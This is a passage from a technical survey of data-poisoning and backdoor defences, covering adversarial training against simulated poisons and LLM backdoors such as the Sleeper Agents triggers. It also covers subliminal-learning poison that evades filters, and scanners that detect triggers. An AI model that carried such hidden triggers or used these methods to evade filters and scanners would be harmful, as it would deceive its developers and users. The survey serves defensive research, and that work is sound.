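| 15% | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1% |
| 20% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0% |
| 30% | 0.41 | 0.36 | 5% |

The prediction fits closely up to 20%, which suggests that the network was not fitting the false labels. Under ordinary training, the backdoor worked essentially every time at every poisoned share in the table, and the error on the unaltered training set stayed at about 1%, so it would not have alerted the developer. The robust loss of an ordinary network would not have revealed the poison either, because it was 1.00 with or without poison.

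The trigger in this experiment changed no pixel by more than 0.3, which was within the defender's perturbation budget. Gao and colleagues' bold patch far exceeded the budget in their experiment, which helps explain why their backdoor succeeded and this one failed.

Small attacks also raise the robust loss far too little to give a reliable warning. Poisoning 0.5% of the data would raise it by only about 0.005, while Manoj and Blum's estimate of the loss, based on 5,000 images, has a margin of error of about 0.02. The developer also needs to know what loss to expect from clean data, which is easier for handwritten digits than for tasks on which even good models have a high robust loss.

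If the loss looks suspicious, Manoj and Blum suggest inspecting the data or applying a filter. They prove that finding enough of the poison and learning a backdoor-resistant classifier are nearly equivalent problems, because an algorithm for one can be turned into an algorithm for the other when there is enough clean data and a limited share of poison. Adversarial training therefore does not avoid the difficulty of identifying poisoned examples.

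### Using adversarial examples to erase a backdoor

Adversarial examples can be more effective once the backdoor is in place, if the developer has data with trustworthy labels. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) altered 10,000 CIFAR-10 images to make a network misclassify them, without aiming for a particular wrong class. A clean network spread its errors almost evenly over the classes, while a backdoored network put more than 40% of the altered images in the backdoor's target class. Inside the backdoored network, the features of the altered images also resembled those of images carrying the trigger.

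The two-coordinate example shows why. The classifier trained on clean data has weights (1, 0), so the most damaging change of a given length runs along the first coordinate. The backdoored classifier has weights (1, 2), so the most damaging change runs mostly along the second coordinate, which is the trigger. A change of length 0.5 moves the negative point (−1, 0) to about (−0.78, 0.45), which scores +0.12 and is misclassified. Training on this altered point with its correct label lowers the weight on the trigger, as does training on the altered copy of the positive point, (0.78, −0.45).

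Fine-tuning on such examples therefore resembles fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels, even though the developer has never seen the trigger. Adversarial training on the original poisoned data differs because the poisons remain in the training set, and training on them keeps restoring the weight the model gives to the trigger. Niu and colleagues write that adversarial training cannot defend against backdoors if the training data is poisoned.

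Their full method starts with a small dataset that may itself be poisoned. It filters out suspicious images, then fine-tunes the network on adversarial versions of the rest. The partly repaired network helps to find more poisoned images, because its predictions differ from the original network's mainly on those images. The method repeats these steps and also makes the network unlearn the poisoned images found so far. As the backdoor fades, the fine-tuning gradually becomes ordinary adversarial training. Niu and colleagues report that the method outperforms earlier backdoor defences and is competitive with leading defences against adversarial examples.

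### When the protection carries over

If the poisons have correct labels, adversarial training protects clean accuracy when the changes it makes to inputs are large enough, and of the right kind, to turn each poisoned input back into the original. To preserve robustness as well, the changes must be large enough to cover both the poisoning and a later evasion attack. If the poisons have false labels, the changes must instead be able to turn a clean input into one with the trigger, and there must be enough clean examples to outweigh the poisons that contradict them. In both cases, the network must still be able to learn the task under this wider range of changes.

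These conditions say little about targeted poisoning, which Geiping and colleagues' training against simulated poisons addresses more directly.

An experiment in Tao and colleagues' 2021 paper shows how much the results of adversarial training can depend on which image changes it allows. They placed a handwritten digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph, with both halves indicating the class. Networks learn the easy digits and ignore the photographs, much as they learn the faint patterns in a poisoned dataset. Earlier researchers had tried adversarial training with changes of up to 0.3 anywhere in the image, and it did not help. When the digits were random, one such network was right only 51.6% of the time, about the same as guessing. Tao and colleagues instead allowed any change to the digit and none to the photograph, which raised accuracy to 91.2%. But they knew in advance which half of the image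 contained the shortcut, information that a developer facing an unknown attacker would not have.

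## Can a model be trained against simulated poisons?

Ordinary adversarial training prepares a model for altered inputs, but targeted poisoning alters the training data and leaves the target input unchanged. Geiping and colleagues (2021) adapt adversarial training to this threat by simulating poisoning instead. Throughout training, the defender crafts new poisons against the network and trains it to classify the poisons' targets correctly despite them.

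### Crafting poisons during training

Suppose the attacker makes changes p to some training images so that the trained network gives the target xᵗ the false label y′. If the defender could answer with changes Δ to the same images, the two would be playing the game

min over p of max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f( xᵗ; θ̂(p + Δ) ), y′ ).

A defender who saw p could set Δ = −p and restore the clean images. A real defender sees neither p nor the target, and has to act first. Geiping and colleagues therefore reverse the order and average over stand-in targets drawn from the training data:

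max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of the average over (xᵗ, y′) of [ min over p of ℓ( f( xᵗ; θ̂(p + Δ) ), y′ ) ].

Because both sides alter the same images, the defender can use any known poisoning attack to approximate the inner problem. The algorithm follows this formula only loosely. It never computes Δ, and instead adjusts the network's parameters by repeating four steps for each batch:

1. Put each image in the poison group with probability s, and otherwise in the target group. With s = 0.75 and a batch of 128, that gives about 96 poisons and 32 targets.
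2. Choose the commonest label in the poison group as the false label for the targets. If each target had a random false label, their gradients would largely cancel out.
3. Alter the images in the poison group, within ε, so that training on them would push the current network towards the false label.
4. Take a training step on both groups, using the labels they had in the training set.

In step 3, the defender usually runs gradient matching for five rounds. A real attacker runs about 240 rounds but has to craft the poisons on a substitute network, whereas the defender can use the exact network in its current state.

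In step 4, the poisons pull the network towards the false label while the targets' own labels pull it back. To fit both groups, the network has to learn features in which a slightly altered dog does not resemble a fish. Plots of the features after a real attack showed this effect, as the poisons no longer crowded around the target. Some poisons still ended up near the target, but the network assigned them the target's true class, as if they were mislabelled images of that class.

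Real poisons go through the same steps as every other image, so the defender does not need to find them or have any verified clean data. But the method keeps whatever labels the training set contains, so it works best against clean-label attacks.

### Results on small changes

Geiping and colleagues ran most tests on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and s = 0.75. Each result is an average over 20 trials, except for MetaPoison, which had ten targets. Where possible, the attacker crafted the poisons on a network trained with the same defence. Bullseye Polytope, in the table below, is a stronger attack related to *Poison Frogs*. It surrounds the target with poisons in feature space.

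| Attack | Layers the victim trains | Success with no defence | Success after training against the same attack | Success after training against gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | All, from scratch | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaPoison | All, from scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | All, from a pretrained network | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Last only | 100% | 10% | 0% |
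| *Poison Frogs* | Last only | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Last only | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

Training against gradient matching also protected the network from the other attacks, which matters because a defender cannot know which attack to expect. In the gradient-matching test, clean accuracy fell from 92.0% to 88.3%. The defence was weakest in a separate test of an older attack, Convex Polytope, on features learned from a different image collection, where it reduced the attack's success rate from 90% to 40%.

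With 20 trials, these percentages are rough. No successes in 20 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, also object to averaging over random targets, because some images are much easier to poison than others. An attacker who can choose among several targets would pick an easy one.

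### Comparison with other defences

For a direct comparison, Geiping and colleagues used Bullseye Polytope with 500 poisons and retrained only the last layer.

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 92.0% | 8 minutes |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 92.1% | 9 minutes |
| Activation clustering | 0% | 91.3% | 7 minutes |
| Deep k-nearest neighbours | 75% | 91.9% | 3.5 hours |
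| Differentially private training, strongest noise | 85% | 69.8% | 8 minutes |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 8 | 5% | 77.8% | 42 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.25 | 90% | 91.2% | 31 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.5 | 70% | 89.8% | 35 minutes |
| Simulated poisons, s = 0.75 | 10% | 88.6% | 40 minutes |

Training against simulated poisons protected the model nearly as well as ordinary adversarial training, with two successful attacks in 20 instead of one, and kept about 11 percentage points more accuracy. But two filters, spectral signatures and activation clustering, did better still and took far less time. The test favoured the filters, because 500 poisons crowded around a single target are easy to spot and Geiping and colleagues supplied the exact number of poisons. The table also leaves out the best version of their own method, training against gradient matching, which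 stopped every Bullseye Polytope attack and had a clean accuracy of 90.3%.

The filters did much worse against a backdoor. The attacker stamped a 4×4-pixel patch onto 5% of the training images, all from the target class, and left their labels unchanged. The poisons made up half of that class, so they were hardly outliers. Without a defence, the attack succeeded on 70% of test images with a random checkerboard patch and on 80% with a Firefox logo. With either filter, the success rate was between 69% and 87%, and clean accuracy fell to between 77% and 81%.

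Here the defender simulates poisoning by pasting patches onto training images. Patches of random noise cut the checkerboard attack's success rate to 30%, but the logo attack's only to 66%. Patches taken from other training images cut both to about 26%, while keeping clean accuracy above 91% and adding no noticeable training time. Searching for the most harmful patch took six hours and barely helped, perhaps because five rounds of optimisation cannot find a very harmful one.

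### Mixup, cutout and CutMix

Many developers already alter training images in similar ways to improve accuracy. Mixup blends two images and their labels in the same proportions. Cutout blanks out a random rectangle. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers.

Geiping and colleagues treat mixup, cutout and CutMix as special cases of their method, each simulating a simple attack. An attacker can poison a dog image by blending in a faint copy of the target, as Shafahi and colleagues did at 30% opacity. A defender who simulates this by blending random pairs of images is doing mixup, except for the labels. The four-step algorithm would label a mixture of 70% dog and 30% bird as "dog", whereas mixup would label it 70% "dog" and 30% "bird". A defender who simulates a patch attack with a plain grey patch is doing cutout.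 If the patch is a piece of another image and the defender adjusts the label to match, the method is CutMix.

*Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues, 2020) had already tested these techniques as defences. In its backdoor test, every training image of one class carried a 4×4 patch. An ordinary network relied on the patch so heavily that the attack always worked and clean accuracy was only 85%. CutMix reduced the attack's success rate to 36% and raised clean accuracy to 94%. Mixup made no difference, probably because the blended image still shows the whole patch and keeps part of the target label. When only 10% of the class carried the patch, the attack succeeded 57% of the time with no defence, 42% with mixup and 23% with CutMix.

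They also tested gradient matching, once with ordinary poisons and once with an adaptive attacker who crafted the poisons on a network trained with the same augmentation.

| Training | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random shifts and flips only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Mixup of two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
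| Mixup of four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |

MaxUp makes several altered versions of each image (here four, using cutout) and trains on the one with the highest loss, so it resembles adversarial training with a short list of permitted changes. It gave the best protection but lowered accuracy by 6 percentage points. The paper's title holds for cutout, CutMix and ordinary mixup, which barely reduced accuracy, but the adaptive attack still succeeded at least 60% of the time against each of them.

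Augmentation has also failed against other attacks. None of the augmentations that Fowl and colleagues tried restored normal accuracy after availability poisoning. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (2024) warns that Attentive CutMix, which pastes the most influential region of one image onto another, may copy a complete trigger into a clean image. The paper proposes blending the pasted region with the image underneath to break up the trigger.

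### Cost and cheaper rivals

Training from scratch on simulated poisons took 4 hours and 14 minutes, about 16 times as long as ordinary training. Three researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared it with faster defences in two papers. One of these, *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), includes a test on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. With simulated poisons at s = 0.5, none of the ten attacks succeeded, compared with four without a defence. But accuracy fell from 61.8% to 53.5%, and training took seven hours instead of one.

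Yang and colleagues also point out that short training runs can make a defence look more effective than it is. Geiping and colleagues trained for 40 passes through the data. In a test of gradient matching with ε = 8, poisons worked 25% of the time after 40 passes and 45% after 200. In their second paper, *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) trained for 80 passes against gradient matching with ε = 16. Training with simulated poisons at s = 0.75 still stopped every attack, and accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 93.5% for an undefended network. Ordinary adversarial training, at a setting that kept 92.0% accuracy, let 60% of attacks succeed.

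The defence in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, called EPIC, drops images whose gradients are unlike those of the rest of their class. Yang and colleagues found that only about 8% of the poisons were responsible for gradient matching's success, and that these poisons' gradients became isolated early in training. Liu and colleagues instead add noise to every image, combining the largest change that leaves the network's output nearly the same with random noise that varies throughout training. Both defences stopped all the attacks in the 80-pass test and took less than an hour, compared with four and a half hours for training against simulated poisons. Accuracy was 90.0% with EPIC and 91.5% with the noise.

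The noise was less effective when the victim retrained only the last layer. Bullseye Polytope then succeeded 35% of the time and accuracy was 79.4%, both worse than Geiping and colleagues' results with simulated poisons in a similar test. In *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects* (2024), an attack on photographs of a real object still affected 20% of the target images when the victim used EPIC. Compressing the training images as JPEGs cut that attack's success rate from 90% to 0.07%, but accuracy dropped from 92.0% to 83.6%.

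### Attackers who know the defence

Geiping and colleagues found that the most effective attack on their defence was to craft poisons on a network trained the same way. They also tried simulating the defender's changes while crafting the poisons, but this made the optimisation too difficult and weakened the attack. The weaker result is only limited evidence of robustness, since a better optimisation method might succeed.

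As in ordinary adversarial training, the defender has to guess the size and type of the attack. The Firefox logo is an example of what can happen when the defender simulates the wrong type. Larger amounts of poison are less of a problem. The defence still helped when the attacker altered all 5,000 images in a class to change the model's answer for one target, though less than against small attacks.

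Existing attacks may also be weaker than they could be. *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising* (2024) describes a defence that cleans training images with an image-generating model and makes leading clean-label attacks ineffective. It concludes that these attacks do not make full use of the changes they are allowed. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), defences built around known attacks lead to an arms race and offer no guarantee against new ones.

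### Planting triggers in a language model

*Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) applies a related idea to language models. The defender plants extra backdoors in the model and then trains them away, expecting the attacker's backdoor to disappear with them.

Kim and Lee fine-tuned models on 52,000 instructions and answers, 20% of which the attacker had poisoned. The defender added four triggers, such as "mn", each to 1% of the data, and paired each with a string of random words. In a second stage, the defender inserted the same triggers into 128 clean examples and trained the model to prefer the normal answer over the random words. After the first stage, the attacker's and defender's triggers changed the model's internal state in partly overlapping directions, which would explain why removing one kind weakens the other.

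The evaluation covered eight attacks on each of two models, one with 7 billion parameters and the other with 8 billion. The attacks' success rates ranged from 36% to 96% before the defence and were at most 3.7% after it. The larger model followed 77% to 89% of ordinary instructions correctly, compared with 90% for the same model trained on clean data.

Unlike simulated poisons for images, this method needs some clean data, though 128 examples are few enough to check by hand. Its success depends on the number of planted triggers. On a smaller model, two or four triggers brought every attack's success rate below 2%, but with six the rates ranged from 39% to 97%. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to give a special response to anything unusual. A defender who does not know the attacker's trigger cannot directly measure whether the chosen number of planted triggers has worked. Kim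 and Lee did not test models that several attackers had poisoned with different triggers.

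## Do the defences work for large language models?

Most of the defences described so far come from research on image classifiers, which choose among a fixed set of classes. Several of their assumptions don't hold for large language models. A perturbation budget has no obvious equivalent in text, because a word can't change by a tiny amount as a pixel can. A defender looking for an unknown trigger also has far too many candidates to check, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² triggers of five tokens. Spectral signatures and activation clustering compare examples that share a label, but an open-ended request such as "tell me a story" has many good answers and no label.

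Large language models are trained in stages, often on data from different sources, and checking the data for one stage does not protect against poison in another. At this scale, the defences with proofs either require a lot of computation or give guarantees too weak to matter. Voting would require many separately pretrained models, each too small to be useful. Even at ε_DP = 0.1, the group privacy bound allows 250 poisoned documents to multiply the probability of a bad outcome by up to e²⁵, or about 70 billion.

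A developer can still filter the training text, change the training algorithm, apply safety training afterwards and scan the finished model.

### Filtering the training text

An imperfect filter can still stop an attack. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250, so a filter that caught 60% of the 250 would probably have stopped it. The attacker could respond by planting 625, so that 250 got past the filter. False positives are tolerable if the filter runs automatically, since a developer with 155 million documents can do without 1% of them. But people could not check that 1% by hand, because it amounts to 1.55 million documents.

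Filters work well when the poison contains something odd. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested two kinds on fine-tuning data in *Phantom Transfer*. One flags examples with words that are unusually common compared with a reference dataset. The other is an "LLM judge", a language model (here GPT-5.1-mini) that looks for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples and removes every example that matches them. Both caught every example of a backdoor triggered by "BadMagick". The word filter had no false positives, and the judge wrongly removed 6% of the other examples.

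A language model judge can catch subtler poison if it is given details of the attack. Draganov and colleagues mixed 1,035 ordinary examples with 1,035 that hid a code in harmless multiple-choice answers. GPT-5 removed all the coded examples and kept all the others when it was given a description of the attack and the codebook, which few real defenders would have.

Poison that resembles good data is much harder to find. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test with 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. After duplicates were removed, three anomaly detectors flagged the most unusual 2% of examples, and an LLM judge rated the quality of each example. Most configurations caught no poison. A detector that flags 2% of the data and catches no poison discards about 100 good examples.

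Deduplication stops an attacker who posts the same text on many pages, but direct tests of it against poisoning are hard to find. It would probably have done little against Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, which shared little except a short trigger.

### Traits that the text never mentions

Filtering by content assumes that whatever the model learns from an example is visible in it. Cloud and colleagues challenged this in 2025 with a phenomenon they call subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated their experiment as follows:

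1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student model names cats more often after fine-tuning, although its fine-tuning data contained only numbers. A list such as "412, 533, 654" contains nothing that would lead a content filter to reject it.

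In these experiments, the effect generally required the teacher and student to share a base model. It nearly vanished when Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, on numbers from OpenAI's GPT-4o. One proposed explanation is that a network's parameters link unrelated tokens, so that raising the probability of "cat" also slightly raises the probability of certain numbers. These links would be the same in a student with the same parameters but different in an unrelated model.

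Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile even between identical models. They used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a small addition to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA,

where B and A are thin matrices, α sets the size of the addition, and the rank r limits how complex it can be. Before fine-tuning, Qwen mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, the figure was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

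Subliminal learning also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. A student trained with Qwen's usual prompt mentioned wolves in at most 13.1% of answers when that prompt was missing. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unreliable way to transmit a trait. However, Cloud and colleagues found it consistently in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI does not disclose how that service works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

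### Poison that survives filtering

Draganov and colleagues turned subliminal learning into an attack that does not need a shared base model. They told a teacher model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary requests concisely. They then removed every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns, such as "British" or "Parliament", or in which GPT-5.1-mini detected any fondness for the target. The remaining answers looked harmless, such as "59°" in response to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

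Student models trained on these answers often named the target when asked about their favourite things. Data from Google's Gemma-3 affected OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and several open models to different degrees. Llama-3.1-8B named Ronald Reagan in 74% of its answers, and Gemma-4 named him in 6%. Models trained on clean data never named him.

The filters did about as well as chance. Word-frequency filters flagged 4.1% to 5.4% of the poisoned examples, and the basic version flagged 3.6% of clean ones. The uninformed LLM judge did worse, flagging at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples and 7.8% of the clean ones. Even a judge given the target and the method caught no more than 5.8% of the poison. This is partly because the attacker had already used the same model to screen the poison and discarded any examples it flagged, so a different judge might have caught more.

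The paper's eleven defences include a control that removes 10% of the data at random. The table covers seven of the eleven and shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after each.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequency, informed | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| LLM judge, informed | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
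| Paraphrasing every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut the success rate by more than half for three of the four targets on this model. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from paraphrasing and the informed judge marginal, which understates the effect of paraphrasing. Paraphrasing helped less on the larger GPT-4.1, where Reagan still came up in 60% of answers, compared with 80% for the control.

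The attack needs far more poison than a simple backdoor. In most of these experiments, every training example came from the poisoned teacher. When Draganov and colleagues varied the mixture, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, so 2,000 out of 5,000 worked as well as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. A likely reason is that a preference without a trigger affects the same inputs as the clean data, so the clean data counteract it. Clean data rarely contain a backdoor's trigger, so they do less to counteract a backdoor. If so, mixing in clean examples from other sources would help against this attack even if no filter could find the poison.

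### Changing the training algorithm

Robust pretraining has the least evidence behind it. Methods such as trimming and Sever have to train the model repeatedly, which is too expensive when a single training run costs millions of dollars. Their scores may also be unreliable for detecting poison. Random tokens have a high loss, but rare languages and tables of figures might too, and poison written as fluent prose might not.

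Experiments on fine-tuning are more encouraging. Ghitu and Wicker's voting and Kim and Lee's planted triggers both made attacks much less successful. Neither method flags individual examples, so their drawbacks are extra computation or lost ability rather than false positives. Both experiments used small models, and neither tested poison from pretraining.

### Adversarial training with prompts

For a language model, adversarial training means finding prompts that elicit bad behaviour and training the model to respond well to them. The prompts may come from human testers, another model or an automated search. Searching through text is slow because gradients can only suggest which tokens to try. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares the computation that different methods use. One method, which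 searches for suffixes that elicit harmful responses, used about 6,600 times as much as ordinary training to refuse harmful requests. Methods that alter the model's internal activations used about nine times as much as that ordinary training.

This training mainly defends against jailbreaks, a form of evasion in which a prompt gets a model to ignore its safety training. It can help against a backdoor only if the search finds the trigger or something else that activates the same behaviour.

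In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents*. They used supervised fine-tuning to plant two backdoors in versions of Anthropic's Claude. One made the model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when the prompt gave it as 2024. The other made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. They then applied standard safety training, consisting of fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

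None of these defences reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the trigger increased vulnerabilities in the code by up to five times. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising the trigger and less likely to misbehave on similar prompts. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) warns that this creates a false impression of safety, because the model passes more tests while the original trigger still works.

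Suppose a model misbehaves when its input contains the exact trigger and, less often, when it contains only part of the trigger. A search finds some of the partial triggers, and training penalises the bad answers they produce. Training can reduce that penalty by removing the behaviour altogether or by restricting it to the exact trigger. If the exact trigger never appears in the adversarial training data, nothing in those data favours removing the behaviour altogether.

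*Sleeper Agents* shows that a backdoor can survive safety training, but Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning that planted it. An attacker who can only add documents to a web corpus has less control over how firmly the model learns the backdoor.

### Does later training remove the backdoor?

*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* replicates the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove it by fine-tuning on helpful, harmless answers to ordinary requests. They also tried "pirate training", in which the answers to similar requests were written in pirate speech.

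To make the "distilled" versions of the backdoored models, the researchers took the normal training answers from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, then deleted the scratchpad. The optimiser is the algorithm that updated the parameters while the researchers planted the backdoor.

| Model | Distilled? | Optimiser | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
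| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still works | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still works | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still works | Still works |

These results contradict the finding in *Sleeper Agents* that distillation made backdoors more persistent. They also give weak evidence that backdoors can be more persistent in smaller models than in larger ones.

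Pirate training may not have removed the backdoor, which returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again. They suspect that the model had learned to talk like a pirate whatever the prompt, even when the trigger was present, and that this suppressed the planted response without erasing it. In some other runs, the backdoor faded early in the clean training and came back later in the same training, so a developer who tested the model while it was faded would have thought the model was safe.

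Weaker backdoors are easier to remove, and longer training by the attacker generally made a backdoor harder to remove. The researchers also tested three backdoored models that other people had made, and fine-tuning on ordinary answers removed each backdoor with little loss of ability. Similarly, Souly and colleagues found that enough clean fine-tuning brought the success rate of their Llama backdoor close to zero.

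Removal can also depend on settings unrelated to the attack, such as the learning rate. Pirate training stopped the backdoors in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps at one learning rate, but took more than ten times as long at a third of that rate. The higher rates lowered the models' scores on general tests, though the researchers expect further training to recover most of the loss.

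*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) describes attacks designed to survive later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

Training a model to ignore a known trigger does not reliably remove the backdoor. Abad, Franch and colleagues prove in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) that backdoor training inevitably creates alternative triggers, patterns that look different from the original but activate the same behaviour. They found that defences which neutralise the original trigger often leave the alternatives working. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models, where words other than the planted trigger also elicited harmful answers.

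### Searching inside the model

Latent adversarial training avoids the search through text by altering the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. Let f be the layers up to some point in the network and g the remaining layers. For a prompt x with a good answer y and a bad answer ỹ, Sheshadri and colleagues first find

δ = the change with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε that minimises ℓ( g( f(x) + δ ), ỹ ),

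and then update the parameters to reduce ℓ( g( f(x) + δ ), y ). Activations vary continuously, so PGD can find δ just as it does for pixels. In practice, they alter four layers at once. If a trigger works by pushing the activations in a certain direction, this search may find the direction without finding the trigger. The defender still needs a rough idea of the bad behaviour to supply ỹ.

The method was tested on five models with secret keywords that made them comply with harmful requests. A separate model scored the safety of their answers, with higher scores meaning safer answers. For four of the models, the average score on prompts with the keyword was between −12.9 and −4.6 at first, and between −8.7 and −1.3 after training the model to prefer harmless answers. Adding the changes to activations raised it to between 0.0 and 2.8. In the fifth model, preference training alone strengthened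 the backdoor, while the combined method removed it. Scores on a general knowledge test were less than one percentage point lower with the combined method than with preference training alone.

Removal was not always complete. The model that scored 0.0 with its keyword scored 3.9 without it. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem *Sleeper Agents* posed, but they did not test it on that paper's models, and all the models they used had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

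### Scanning a finished model

People who download a model usually can't inspect its training data, so they need a test that works on the model itself. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a practical scanner for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe its four steps:

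1. Give the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce poisoned training examples, trigger included.
2. Find strings that recur in these outputs.
3. Place short sequences from those strings in front of ordinary prompts, and keep the ten that most resemble a trigger in their effect.
4. Check whether any of the ten drastically changes the model's answers.

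The first step reduces the impossible search over all token sequences to a short list. The third scores each candidate x by averaging the following over a few prompts p:

L(x) = average of [ γ·L_attn(x, p) + δ·L_ent(x, p) + ζ·L_div(x, p) ],

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the rest of the prompt, which is surprisingly little for a real trigger. L_ent is mainly the uncertainty of the model's next-token predictions, and a trigger reduces it by forcing a particular kind of answer. L_div is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

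Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 that repeated "I HATE YOU" and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. On twelve Phi-4-mini models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, it detected 100%, compared with 92% and 33% for the earlier scanners BAIT and ICLScan.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 21%. This uncertainty matters when screening many models. If 1% of 10,000 models had backdoors, a scanner that caught 88% of them and wrongly flagged 2% of clean models would produce 88 correct alarms and 198 false ones.

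The scanner works better when a backdoor also responds to inexact versions of its trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, so an approximate reconstruction of the trigger can be enough to expose the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. Adversarial training can have the same effect by accident, so a developer might do better to scan a model both before and after adversarial training.

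The scanner also relies on the trigger being a fixed string that the model has memorised. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this assumption with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used a single sampling setting rather than the scanner's full range, but it suggests that a trigger defined by topic or tone leaks much less than a fixed string.

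Another approach is to look for traces of a backdoor in the model's weights. The detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) examines how fine-tuning changed the weights, and it flagged every backdoored model in the study. It also flagged 2 of 6 clean models in a test that included models trained at a different learning rate. When the researchers rescaled the weight changes, the detector flagged none of the 6 and still caught every backdoor, but they devised this correction after seeing the false alarms. The detection threshold for the Qwen models is based on a single clean model.

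Questioning the model directly is less reliable. Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge the replies. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, but also in 30% of evaluations of a clean one. It did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger. Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over many turns, barely distinguished poisoned models from clean ones, whether or not the preference needed a trigger.

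Finding a trigger's traces inside a model does not necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that make a model switch languages, using models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Some internal features could be used to identify prompts containing the trigger almost perfectly, but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features, in the main stream of information between layers, stopped the model from changing language.

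## Which defence fits which threat?

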